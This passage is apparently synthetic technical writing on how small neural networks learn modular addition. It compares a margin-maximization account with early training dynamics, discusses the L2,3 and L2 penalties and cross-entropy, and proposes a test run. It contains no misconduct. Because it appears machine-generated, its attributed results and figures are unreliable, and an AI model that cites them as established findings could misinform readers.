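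False peaks therefore show that the network has a shared input list, but they can't be used to tell which account is right. A very wide network with separate lists could reach the maximum margin simply because its phases are random.

### What the margin curves can show

The networks in the 2023 experiments were not wide enough for random phases to explain a margin close to γ*. Suppose that each of 500 neurons has the optimal form, the same length, a random frequency for p = 71 and independent random phases. The correct answer's lead over a given wrong answer on a given input then has a mean close to γ* and a standard deviation of about 13 percent of that mean. The smallest of the 352,870 leads would be about four standard deviations below the mean, so the normalized margin would be roughly half of γ*. With random phases, reaching 90 percent of γ* would take on the order of 15,000 neurons.

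The margin curves of Morwani and colleagues rise toward γ*. A margin well above half of γ* would show that training had adjusted the phases and lengths of the neurons to one another. The strength of this evidence depends on how close the curves came to γ*, but the text gives no final value. The curves do not show that the margin determined each neuron's frequency, since the early dynamics could have done that.

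Neurons that grow independently would not produce this balance. He and colleagues note that ordinary training with a squaring activation is often unstable, because the few neurons whose phases start closest to alignment outgrow all the others. The theory for groups avoids this by fixing the neurons' lengths. He and colleagues also measured how the loss depends on the diversity of frequencies and phases, using 128 neurons with a fixed scale and p = 23. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. It was 4.82 with all the frequencies but phases from only a fifth of the circle.

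Cross-entropy can create the balance once the logits are no longer small, because it pushes down each wrong answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability. Suppose a network for p = 71 has false peaks and an average lead of 5.5, which is about the lead at the global minimum for the penalty in the 2023 run. On an input with a ≠ b, each false peak has a probability of 4.5 percent and every other wrong answer has 0.28 percent, so the gradient pushes down on each false peak 16 times as hard. Making all wrong answers equally likely would lower the cross-entropy from 0.33 to 0.24 without increasing the norm.

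This suggests that early training selects the neurons and later training balances them. The same loss drives both stages. It rewards the average lead while the logits are small, and increasingly rewards equal leads as the logits grow. The certificate proof follows the same two steps.

Even the second stage need not involve the margin. If a network with one-hot inputs reaches zero squared error, up to a constant added to all logits, then all wrong answers have the same logit. If its neurons also have the optimal form, its normalized L2,3 margin is exactly γ*, even though squared error does not favor a larger margin. Some exact solutions do not reach γ*, such as Tian's solutions with four neurons per frequency. But a margin curve that does reach γ* could in principle come from either loss.

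Tian objects that the margin theorem needs a special L2,3 penalty, which He and colleagues also call non-standard. This doesn't affect the proof, but it limits what the proof can explain about ordinary training, especially since an L2 penalty can favor a small set of frequencies in a network with square activations.

The special penalty also affects how neurons grow. In a network of degree 3, the loss makes a neuron of length ℓ grow at a relative rate proportional to ℓ. A penalty on the cubed L2,3 norm shrinks it at a relative rate also proportional to ℓ, so the balance between growth and decay is the same for long and short neurons. A squared L2 penalty shrinks all neurons at the same relative rate, so short neurons tend to disappear while long ones remain. The choice of norm may therefore have helped the 2023 runs keep enough neurons at every frequency to reach a high margin.

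A direct test would record three quantities throughout a run with separate input lists and 500 neurons: the share of each neuron's weights at its main frequency, the normalized margin, and the differences among the leads. If early dynamics selects the neurons, each neuron should concentrate on one frequency while the normalized margin is still at or below roughly half of γ*, and the margin should rise later as the leads become equal. If margin maximization selects them, the neurons should still mix frequencies when the worst examples begin to dominate the gradient. Repeating the run with squared error and no penalty would show whether the later rise in the margin depends on cross-entropy. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's runs, features improved while the loss stayed flat, so it may be better to measure the features directly than to infer their progress from the loss.
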